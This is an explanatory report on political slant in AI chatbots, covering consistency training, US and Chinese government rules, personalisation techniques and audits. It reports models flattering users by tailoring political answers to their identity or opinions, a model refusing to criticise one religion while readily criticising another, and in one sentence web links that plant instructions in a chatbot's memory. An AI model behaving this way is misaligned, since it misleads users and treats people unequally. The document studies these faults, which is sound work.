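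A rule about fairness is also hard to train on one response at a time, because a double standard only shows when two responses are compared. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of asking GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. The model wrote a long list of charges against Christianity, from covering up abuse to colonialism, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticise particular doctrines, movements or practices. Either approach would be defensible if the model had applied it to both religions.

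The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, built a test from 50 such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue both for and against each subject. A second model grades the responses in two ways. For "Sentiment Consistency", it checks the two responses in a pair for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking and selective caveats. For "Helpfulness Consistency", it grades each response separately on whether it does what the user asked.

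Each score makes up for a weakness in the other. A model can treat both sides alike by hedging everything, but then it helps neither. It can also be helpful by enthusiastically adopting whatever stance the user requests, while its rhetoric may be much harsher about one side's heroes than the other's.

The training works like this. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning response to serve as reference points. The model in training then writes its own response, and Gemini places it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A score of 3, midway between the two, earns the most. Gemini also grades the response's helpfulness, and the team multiplies the two:

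reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

Multiplying the balance and helpfulness scores prevents a refusal from earning credit just for being perfectly balanced. If a refusal scored 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, it would get half the maximum score if the two were added, but it gets zero when they are multiplied. On a second set of prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness. The learning algorithm has the model try each prompt several times and makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

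Phan and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, with about 500 prompts of each kind. They used GPT-5.5 to grade the final test so that the model could not score well just by having learned what Gemini rates highly.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
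| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The improvement over the original Qwen is large for roughly 1,000 prompts. The lead over much bigger models is less meaningful, because the team trained Qwen for the qualities the test measures, using the same list of techniques, and the other companies did not. The grader still found unequal rhetoric in many pairs after Qwen's training.

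The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is also misleading, because the score averages helpfulness without comparing the two sides. A model that always helped the left fully and the right halfway would score 75%, the same as one that helped both sides equally at that level. Anthropic's public set of matched requests provides better evidence, because it does compare the two sides and the team did not write it. On that set, the trained Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%, compared with 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% for GPT-5.5.

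Phan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, giving Claude models Anthropic's published instruction to be even-handed. The rhetoric became more equal, but the responses became less helpful by about the same amount, so the average of the two scores hardly changed. That fits the earlier finding that an instruction to be neutral can add careful-sounding words without changing much else. Training can apparently improve both qualities at once, though the evidence so far comes from only one small model.

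During training, the method moves each response towards the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning text, both written by Gemini, without comparing the model's responses about Obama with its responses about Reagan. If Gemini's left-leaning text is mild and its right-leaning text extreme, the "balanced" midpoint will be off-centre. The team checked for this, but not with reference texts written by people. The pairs also involve a judgement, because two presidents have different records and an honest critic may have more to say about one of them.

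The trained model's own choices between policy proposals became somewhat more centrist but stayed within the same range as before. Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the position most people would accept. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates and recommends policy.

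### What the US government requires of the models it buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. In December, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to carry it out in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restates the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their outputs.

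The neutrality principle exempts political judgements that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A federal speechwriter can therefore ask for the case for stricter immigration limits and get it without rebuttals. The exemption also seems to allow a developer to write a political judgement into the system prompt, as long as users can easily read it. The order itself lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt. But the memo also says, without exemption, that models must be neutral and nonpartisan, so it is unclear whether an agency could buy an openly conservative or progressive chatbot.

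The word "intentionally" also matters, because if a model leans left due to the web pages in its training text, nobody has necessarily encoded a judgement on purpose. The memo doesn't settle whether a developer who knows about that lean and leaves it alone has encoded it intentionally.

Agencies apply the principles mostly through contracts and paperwork. Every new contract for a language model must include compliance terms, and where practicable, agencies should add these terms to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where they can.

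An agency must ask the vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card (which usually describes the training and lists test scores), guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. None of these has to include a test of political slant. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can also ask about system prompts, what the filters block, and the results of bias tests, including tests with matched political prompts. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with any government other than the US federal government. Read literally, that includes Colorado as well as China.

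Under the memo, agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor who refuses to correct a violation. But the memo sets no pass mark and names no official test, so agencies have to use their own judgement. Vought writes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Two agencies could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

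There is a good case for rules of this kind. A government that uses a model to answer citizens' questions is responsible for what it tells them, and citizens can't take their questions to a different government. Even determined opponents of federal pressure on AI companies accept part of this argument. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, concedes that the order "may well be permissible" for models that the government itself buys.

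They object to the list of ideas that the order singles out, which includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism, all targets of the American right. The memo's two principles are worded neutrally, but a vendor who wants the contract knows which kind of slant the government is worried about. If a company finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to maintain a separate federal version, the government's preferences could affect the default for everyone else.

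### The FTC's theory of deception

A purchasing rule binds only companies that want to sell to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed going much further. On July 1, 2026, it issued a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which appeared in the Federal Register six days later. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it. Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, in Executive Order 14365, as part of an effort to override state laws on AI.

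The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems will faithfully pursue what users ask for or would expect, within the limits of the technology. It argues that consumers reasonably believe this, so a company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal misleads them. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices".

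Ordinary factual errors, or "hallucinations", don't count, because the company didn't design the model to make them. Steering also doesn't count if the company discloses it prominently enough to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service isn't prominent enough, and xAI's posting of Grok's prompts on a website for programmers might not be either.

The proposal is partly aimed at Colorado, whose AI law tries to prevent discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. The FTC argued that the law appears to push companies to alter their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could therefore be breaking federal law. The FTC also said that federal law overrides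 state laws that require such deception.

Critics agree that some of this is ordinary consumer law. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepts that AI companies have no special exemption, that a good motive doesn't excuse misleading people, and that fine print can't correct a false impression. Sayyed used to direct the FTC's policy planning office and now works for TechFreedom, a think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation. The FTC has already acted against a company that sold a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. A similar case would be easy to understand if a company advertised a politically neutral chatbot but secretly trained it to favour one party, and users would have little chance of detecting the bias themselves.

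The first problem with the FTC's argument is its evidence that companies made a promise. Much of that evidence is advertising, such as "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed considers too vague for anyone to treat as a guarantee. The FTC also cites a figure that people accept a chatbot's output without checking it more than 90% of the time. This may show that people rely on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train them. They might well expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety and good manners, and the FTC accepts that systems often pursue several goals at once. The FTC's main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is one Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

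"Accuracy" is also a poor standard for much of what people ask. It applies when a model deliberately understates a crime figure, but there is no accurate version of a speech about immigration. Sayyed would limit the policy to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it said it did.

### The free-speech objections, and where the proposal stands

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from punishing people for their viewpoints and, in most circumstances, from forcing them to express one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a social media company's choices about which posts to show, and how to show them, are protected expression. The Court added that it is not the government's job to correct a balance of private speech it considers biased. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that decisions about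 training a chatbot deserve the same protection. They ask readers to imagine an agency ordering newspapers, because they claim to report the truth, to drop any hidden ideological aims or disclose them in a prominent disclaimer.

The comparison is persuasive but not decisive. The Court hasn't ruled on AI output, and in *Moody* Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a choice made by a language model still expresses a human's view. The First Amendment also doesn't protect misleading advertising, and Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is policing advertising, not opinions. That reply works if the FTC attacks a specific false claim, but less well if the "claim" is an implied promise that covers every answer a chatbot gives.

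The FTC's examples all concern goals associated with the left, such as equity or avoiding unequal effects on different groups, which makes its position harder to defend. The draft exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce speech that the Constitution doesn't protect. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates a user's request just as an undisclosed commitment to equity does. Applied neutrally, the FTC's theory would also cover a secret instruction that moved a chatbot to the right. Public Knowledge and its allies warn that a future Commission could use the same power against models whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked.

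Disclosure may not solve the problem. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom argues that making companies label themselves as partisan is compelled speech. The more common legal view is that the government can require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. A list of the sources a model was trained on could qualify, but "we put ideology ahead of accuracy" is an accusation that no company would accept.

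Public Knowledge and its allies therefore suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts. These prompts already exist, and publishing them doesn't force anyone to profess a belief. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some degree of openness about system prompts. This is a better proposal than the FTC's, but it would reveal less than its supporters hope. Phan and colleagues used training alone to substantially change how a model treats the two sides, and none of that would appear in a system prompt. The public would learn more from the results of tests with matched requests, though the three groups think benchmarks aren't yet reliable enough to make compulsory.

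Opposition to the proposal doesn't follow party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but urged the agency to be restrained about its own powers. Sayyed sees no conflict over Colorado's law for the FTC to resolve, because a company could follow the law and tell its users that it does.

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and at the end of August the FTC's entry in the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal. Even a final version wouldn't be binding law, and the FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court. But the FTC could already try the same theory under Section 5 without a policy statement, and a cautious company may change its model to avoid being the test case. Public Knowledge and its allies consider this informal pressure dangerous in itself, because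 courts have nothing to review when a company gives in quietly.

### China's rules cover the content itself

China's requirements are much more direct. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

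A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in February 2024, set numerical requirements for these duties. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model therefore has to discuss the political system in acceptable terms rather than avoid politics altogether. This may help explain why some Chinese models give favourable answers about their government as well as refusing questions about it.

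American companies can still publish a model with any politics, and both the federal memo and the FTC's draft leave room for a slant that is disclosed to users. Chinese providers don't have that option, because disclosing that a model departs from the official line would only document the violation. In both countries, though, officials have named ideas they don't want models to promote, and companies have a commercial reason to take those objections into account before anyone takes them to court.

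## How a model is fitted to an individual user

Company rules and government demands shape a model's default answers. Developers can adapt those answers to one person, either by giving the model text about the user or by training something for that user alone. Providing text takes few resources, and the text is easy to change. Training can change the model's behaviour more deeply, but it needs more data, and users can't easily inspect the result.

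### Custom instructions

Custom instructions are a short text that a user writes once and the product adds to every new conversation. The woman preparing for the town debate might write that she campaigns for stricter immigration limits and wants speeches without rebuttals. Her text leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. The model reads it before her request, as it reads the developer's system prompt, and a speech without rebuttals becomes more probable. Keeping the text in use takes only the computing needed to read an extra paragraph each time, and she can delete it whenever she likes.

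The model may apply the text too broadly. If she later asks for a neutral summary of an immigration bill, the sentence about her campaign could still influence the answer. Instructions can also weaken over a long conversation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a one-paragraph description of the user directly before a message containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to check. Across 14 models, the description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. When 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding conversation separated the two, the increase was only 3.9 points. The study measured an unwanted effect, but a long conversation would probably weaken a useful instruction in the same way.

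Gârbacea (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but are not very effective at changing its underlying reasoning.

### Memory

With memory, the system writes the text about the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides the process into three steps. A model extracts lasting facts about the user from past conversations, selects those relevant to a new request, and uses them in its response. The developer pays for storage and for the extra computation at each step.

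Zhang and colleagues tested the steps on real conversations and found problems with every step. An additional 22% of the extracted facts were doubtful or wrong, compared with the invented conversations researchers usually use. More than half of the doubtful ones were overgeneralisations, such as that a user was learning French, based on one translation request. Others were details of a task recorded as facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter. If the debater asked for her opponent's speech to practise against, a system like this might record that she favours more immigration.

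The models selected 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant to a new request, while human annotators selected about 20%. Even when the models received only facts that most annotators considered relevant, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised responses as equal to or worse than generic ones. Three annotators gave these ratings, and the people who had held the conversations might have judged differently.

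Writing a summary can also lose useful information. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) found, in a test on 500 people, that a selection of a person's own earlier sentences predicted their answers better than a written summary of the same length.

Some failures are hard for the user to notice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers removed safety information from later answers on unrelated subjects. The political equivalent would be a short answer that drops one side's argument. The user may not have expressed the preference, because "summarise with AI" links on web pages can contain instructions to add something to a chatbot's memory.

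### Adapters: extra weights for each user

An adapter is a small set of extra weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The developer trains it on one user's writing or ratings and adds it to a model whose original weights stay the same.

A common method called LoRA keeps adapters small. Suppose a table of weights inside the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA stores only the change to this table, as two thin tables (4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096) that are multiplied together to produce it. The two tables contain 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. If an adapter covers 64 such tables at two bytes per number, it takes up about 8 megabytes. Adapters for 100 million users would take up more than 800 terabytes, and the company would also have to train each one and load the right one whenever its user typed something.

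The larger problem is having too little data from each user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Adapts to Any* that training separate weights on a few ratings leads to overfitting, where the weights pick up incidental features of the examples. If the debater's five favourite speeches all happen to be short, her adapter may learn to be brief without learning to leave out rebuttals. She can't find the mistake by reading the adapter, as she could with a stored memory, so she has to retrain or delete the adapter to correct it.

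### Reward models that take the user as an input

The reward model described earlier gives each response one score, whoever is asking. A personal reward model adds the user:

shared reward: r(x, y)

personal reward: r(x, y, u)

Here x is the request, y the response and u the user. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into predicted choices by applying the formula given earlier to one person at a time. Suppose the plain speech scores two points higher than the other speech for the debater and two points lower for her neighbour. The formula predicts that she will choose the plain speech 88% of the time and he will choose it 12% of the time. A shared model trained equally on both people's choices would give the two speeches the same score, which helps neither person. With personal scores, a model need not give everybody the same answer when raters split 60:40.

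The developer can supply u as text about the user's past choices, as a learned numerical code, or as a few weights fitted to that user. *FaST* (2025) uses a questionnaire to learn such weights, one for each feature of a response.

A reward model scores responses but doesn't write them. Developers can use it to train the chatbot, or have the chatbot write several responses and show the user the highest-scoring one. Writing eight responses takes about eight times as much computation as writing one, plus the scoring. Any mistake in the reward model also affects which response the user sees, and such mistakes may be large when the model is based on only a few ratings.

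### Learning user types from a few ratings

Nobody will rate thousands of speeches for a chatbot, so developers combine a few ratings from each of many people. Suppose six users each compare a plain speech with a hedged one on two of four subjects.

| User | Immigration | Taxes | Policing | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | plain | plain | – | – |
| Ben | – | plain | plain | – |
| Carla | – | – | plain | plain |
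| Dev | hedged | – | hedged | – |
| Ewa | – | hedged | – | hedged |
| Femi | hedged | – | – | hedged |

Ana and Carla rated no subject in common, but each agrees with Ben on the subjects they both rated. Femi links Dev and Ewa in the same way. A model can therefore learn two types of user and predict the missing ratings, for example that Ana would choose the plain speech on schools.

Real ratings are less consistent, so suppose that the "plain" type chooses plain speeches 90% of the time and the "hedged" type does so 10% of the time. The types are equally common. A new user, Gail, chooses plain, plain and hedged. The probability that she belongs to the plain type is

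(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.9

After three ratings, the chance that she chooses plain next time is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

Hugo fits neither type. He always wants plain speeches on economic subjects and hedged ones on social subjects. If his first three ratings concern taxes, wages and trade, the model assigns a 99.9% probability to his being the plain type, and its predictions about abortion and policing will all be wrong. If he rates two economic and two social subjects, the model assigns equal probability to the two types and predicts 50% for everything, even though his preferences are consistent. More ratings from Hugo won't solve this while the model has only two types. It needs a third type, which it can learn only if there are enough other people like him.

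Working systems use variations on this idea. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into a limited number of prototypes. Cai and colleagues give each user a personal mix of shared scoring functions:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) · φ₁(x, y) + w₂(u) · φ₂(x, y)

All users share the functions φ₁ and φ₂, so the system stores only two weights for each person. Adding more functions brought no noticeable improvement, but a few conversations per person may be too little data to reveal other ways in which people differ.

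Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a pattern can predict choices well without corresponding to any real social group. Naming Ana's type after a group, such as "conservative", would need separate evidence about her politics.

### How much personal models improve predictions

The table shows how often reward models identified the response that a new user preferred. Each new user supplied a few ratings, but the researchers used none of their ratings to train the shared parts of the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

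| Test | New users | Ratings from each user | Best shared model | Best personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM conversations (Cai and colleagues) | about 640, real | about three conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Reddit summaries (Cai and colleagues) | 20, real | 50 pairs | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Chatbot Arena (Xu and colleagues) | 19, real | 12 pairs | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| HelpSteer2 (Xu and colleagues) | 50, simulated | 10 pairs | 67.4% | 71.2% |
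| PersonalLLM (Xu and colleagues) | 100, simulated | 9 pairs | 89.0% | 95.5% |

For real people, personalisation added one to three correct predictions per hundred. The gains were larger for simulated users, but the researchers had built those users by mixing a fixed set of scores in different proportions, so a personal model that also mixes scores suits them unusually well. It may fit real people less well, as with Hugo.

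Even the gains for real people depend on which shared model is used for comparison. On the same Reddit test, Xu and colleagues' shared model reached 64.3%, 3.5 points less than Cai and colleagues' shared model. How well researchers train the shared model can therefore matter more than whether they personalise it. Cai and colleagues also found that four of the personal methods they tested did worse than the shared model for new users on PRISM.

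Few people supply even a dozen ratings. Xu and colleagues found only 38 active Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 usable comparisons for training, and people who rate that often may not resemble everyone else. Extra ratings can also bring little benefit. In a harder version of the HelpSteer2 test, accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0% when each new user gave 50 ratings instead of 10.

Averages can hide users whose choices a model predicts badly. For the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, the model of Cai and colleagues was right 37.9% of the time, less often than a coin toss would be. Some of these users may share Hugo's problem, but luck alone could produce a similar figure. If the model had a 65% chance of being right on each comparison and every user had ten test comparisons, its accuracy for the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. A better check would use one set of ratings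 to identify the users it predicts badly and then test the model on another set from the same users.

None of these tests concerned political answers specifically. They also measured predictions, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that predicting which of two existing responses a user will choose doesn't show that a chatbot would write better ones.

### Steering, inferred preferences and sycophancy

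Suppose the debater receives a speech without rebuttals. She may have asked for one, which is steering. The system may have learned from her past ratings that she likes plain speeches, which is an inferred preference. Or it may have detected her views on immigration and left out rebuttals that would challenge them, which is sycophancy. The speech could be identical in all three cases, so a reader couldn't tell which of these happened.

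Steering succeeds if the answer faithfully follows the stated instruction, while inferring a preference succeeds if the user would recognise and accept that preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that a model should agree when the user is right. They count agreement as sycophantic when the situation calls for correction or qualification.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a Republican. Has crime in our town gone up?" Crime fell by 5% last year but is 10% higher than when the Democratic mayor took office five years ago. A model that tells Republicans about the 10% rise and Democrats about the 5% fall gives each a true figure that suits their party. Since neither asked for their party's case, this is sycophancy. If the user had asked for the strongest figure against the mayor, giving the 10% would be steering. If the user usually prefers short answers, the model can reasonably shorten this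 one, but it should keep both figures.

Testers can check for this by asking the question once with no party stated, once as a Republican and once as a Democrat, then comparing the figures. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on policy opinions. They gave 13 models short news passages with evidence for both sides and asked for an opinion. Some prompts described the user as one of nine American political types, while others contained a first-person argument without a political identity. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the responses from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

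A description of the user was enough to move all 13 models towards the views they associated with that type of user. The gap between the shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users ranged from 4 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. Models that reacted strongly to an identity tended to react less to a stated opinion, so testing only one can miss a model's reaction to the other. When a user labelled a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still moved almost 7 points to the right.

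A stated opinion raised the share of responses that omitted one side's facts or arguments from 9% to 28%, while an identity label raised it to 20%. However, the prompt told the models that they were writing for a user with the given background, so some of the shift may have occurred because the models interpreted this as an instruction to tailor the answer.

A personal profile seems to affect a model's factual answers less than its opinions, but a user who suggests a wrong answer can still make the model less accurate. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested models on philosophy questions with known answers. A user's stated opinion lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points without personal context and 15 points with it. In eight of nine models, the context did not significantly change how often the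 model agreed with a wrong answer. However, *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models often give factual answers that fit a user's earlier statements rather than the truth. Both results could hold if a profile distorts an answer mainly when the profile contains a mistaken belief about that question.

Personal reward models blur the distinction further, because developers can't tell from a rating why the user gave it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's choices between responses to moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers had classed as invalid. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable response more often, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study diverse values, they preferred the less agreeable response more often, by 2 points. If a user rewards agreement, r(x, y, u) will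 learn to score agreement highly, and a developer who wants accurate answers for that user needs a separate check on the facts.

### What products use and what users can control

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini openly offer the two text-based methods, custom instructions and memory. Per-user adapters and personal reward models remain mainly research tools. The text-based methods suit products with many users because, as Gârbacea notes, they avoid storing separate weights for each user.

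In late 2025, users of all three could turn memory off or open a temporary chat that didn't use it. ChatGPT let users read and delete individual saved memories. It could also draw on past conversations more broadly, and users could turn this off but couldn't see a complete list of what it had inferred. Claude let users read and edit a summary of what it remembered.

These controls cover only what the product has stored. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has the personal details mentioned earlier. A model can also guess a user's politics from the wording of a question, which leaves no entry to delete. A list of memories doesn't show which of them affected a particular answer. A user who suspects a memory did can repeat the question in a temporary chat, preferably several times, since answers also vary by chance.

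## Whether personalised answers put users in separate information bubbles

Suppose two opponents in a town debate each ask a chatbot whether immigration lowers wages, and the chatbot draws on a year of conversations with each of them. The worry is that one will read about studies that find lower wages, the other will read about studies that find no effect, and both will become more certain of what they already believed.

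Personalised answers put two users in separate information bubbles only if the users get different answers, the differences match their politics, and the answers move their beliefs apart. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others. Two answers can differ by chance, or because one user is a teenager and the other an economist. A reader can also ignore a slanted answer or argue with it.

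### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory

The best evidence from real accounts is the audit that the Algorithms+Elections Project ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterms. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. Some questions asked for facts, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption or how the tariffs had affected the country. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the user cared most about the cost of living.

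The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together, in random order, and were not told which ones had used memory.

Asking a question twice with memory and twice without it separates the effect of memory from chance. Suppose the answers with memory score +2 and +1, and those without it score 0 and −1. The gaps between an answer with memory and one without are 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, which average 2. But two answers from the same setting also differ by 1 point, so only the remaining 1 point counts as an effect of memory.

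In the real data, this extra gap was 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are), or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a result (p < 0.001). With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05).

These effects are small. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points, which is the average change if one answer in twelve moves by a full point and the rest stay the same. If the ratings followed a bell curve and answers for Republicans and Democrats shifted by this amount in opposite directions, an answer for a random Republican would be further right than one for a random Democrat about 56% of the time, compared with 50% with no shift.

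The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory was on for both, but it was on for half of all the answers, so this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The two endorsements are therefore weak evidence that memory has an effect.

The project's summary describes the personalised answers as containing "more partisan slant", but its main measure doesn't show this, because it measures the distance between answers, not their distance from neutral. In one of the two published examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. In the other, the user was a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy. The judges gave the answer without memory a 0, while the one that used memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.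 Both answers moved towards the user's party, but the Republican's became more balanced and the Democrat's much less so. If the default answer already leans one way, memory can cancel the slant for some users and add to it for others.

Even a small average shift may matter, because an average can hide a large change for a few people, as the Michigan example shows. Memory had the most effect on questions about news, where users are least likely to know enough to notice an omission. The answers seem to have differed mainly in emphasis, with no substantial change in sources or tone, although those with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Users may not be looking for a slant either. Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews by Nick Hagar of Northwestern University in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly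 because they thought it was less biased.

The audit could also have missed some personalisation, because ChatGPT often has some personal details even with memory off. But the researchers chose the questions, the participants were people willing to install the extension, and nobody measured whether the answers changed participants' beliefs. The analysis is preliminary. The project reposted it on November 18 with the same figures and still warned that they might change.

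### How closely answers follow a user's politics in controlled tests

Experiments with invented users find much larger shifts, mainly because they give the model a much clearer signal. The most careful of these, the August 2026 experiment by Fu and colleagues described earlier, used 450 policy dilemmas to test reactions to a user's political identity separately from reactions to a stated opinion.

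Models that were more sensitive to a user's identity tended to be less sensitive to the user's opinions (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Kimi K2.5, the most sensitive to identity, moved away from stated opinions, leaning left when the user argued for the right. When given both kinds of information, the models shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points on the 20-point scale, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 points if the separate shifts were added together. A chatbot that already knows a user's party may therefore shift only a little further when it learns the user's opinions, at least within a single exchange.

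Answers that adapt to a user's identity are more worrying than answers that adapt to a stated opinion. A conservative who favours more immigration might get answers meant for a typical conservative, which would pull them away from their own view and towards the party's. This adaptation is also harder to notice, because it produces fewer one-sided answers than a stated opinion does. The judges found that 18% of the models' ordinary responses treated one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion and to 30% when the model knew the user's identity. The exact sizes are uncertain because the judges were also models, and their ratings matched human ones only moderately well in a check of 100 responses (a correlation of 0.63).

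Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's built-in memory and custom instructions. They set up new accounts and gave ChatGPT four views typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. Getting the views into memory was hard. ChatGPT kept arguing against the Republican user's opposition to diversity programmes, so after 20 messages the researchers ordered it to remember that view.

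The researchers then asked ChatGPT eight questions on other subjects. When the custom instructions contained Republican views, its three ways to improve America included securing the border, local school choice and term limits for Congress. With Democratic views, it suggested fairer school funding, automatic voter registration and clean energy. But when they asked for three news stories from March 2025, its choice of stories showed no relation to the user's politics.

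The study is too small to establish how large the effect is. It used an older model, GPT-4o, and asked most questions once per set-up, so chance differences could be mistaken for political ones, as the similarity scores illustrate. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured the similarity of two answers as the share of all their distinct words that appeared in both. By this measure, the Republican answers based on memory were no closer to the Republican answers based on custom instructions (23%) than to the Democratic answers based on memory (24%), although the two Democratic sets were somewhat more alike (30%). Both Democratic sets were closer to the answers for a user with no stated views (31% and 32%) than the Republican sets were (25% and 26%), which fits the left lean that other tests have found in ChatGPT's defaults.

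### ChatGPT and Grok in longer conversations

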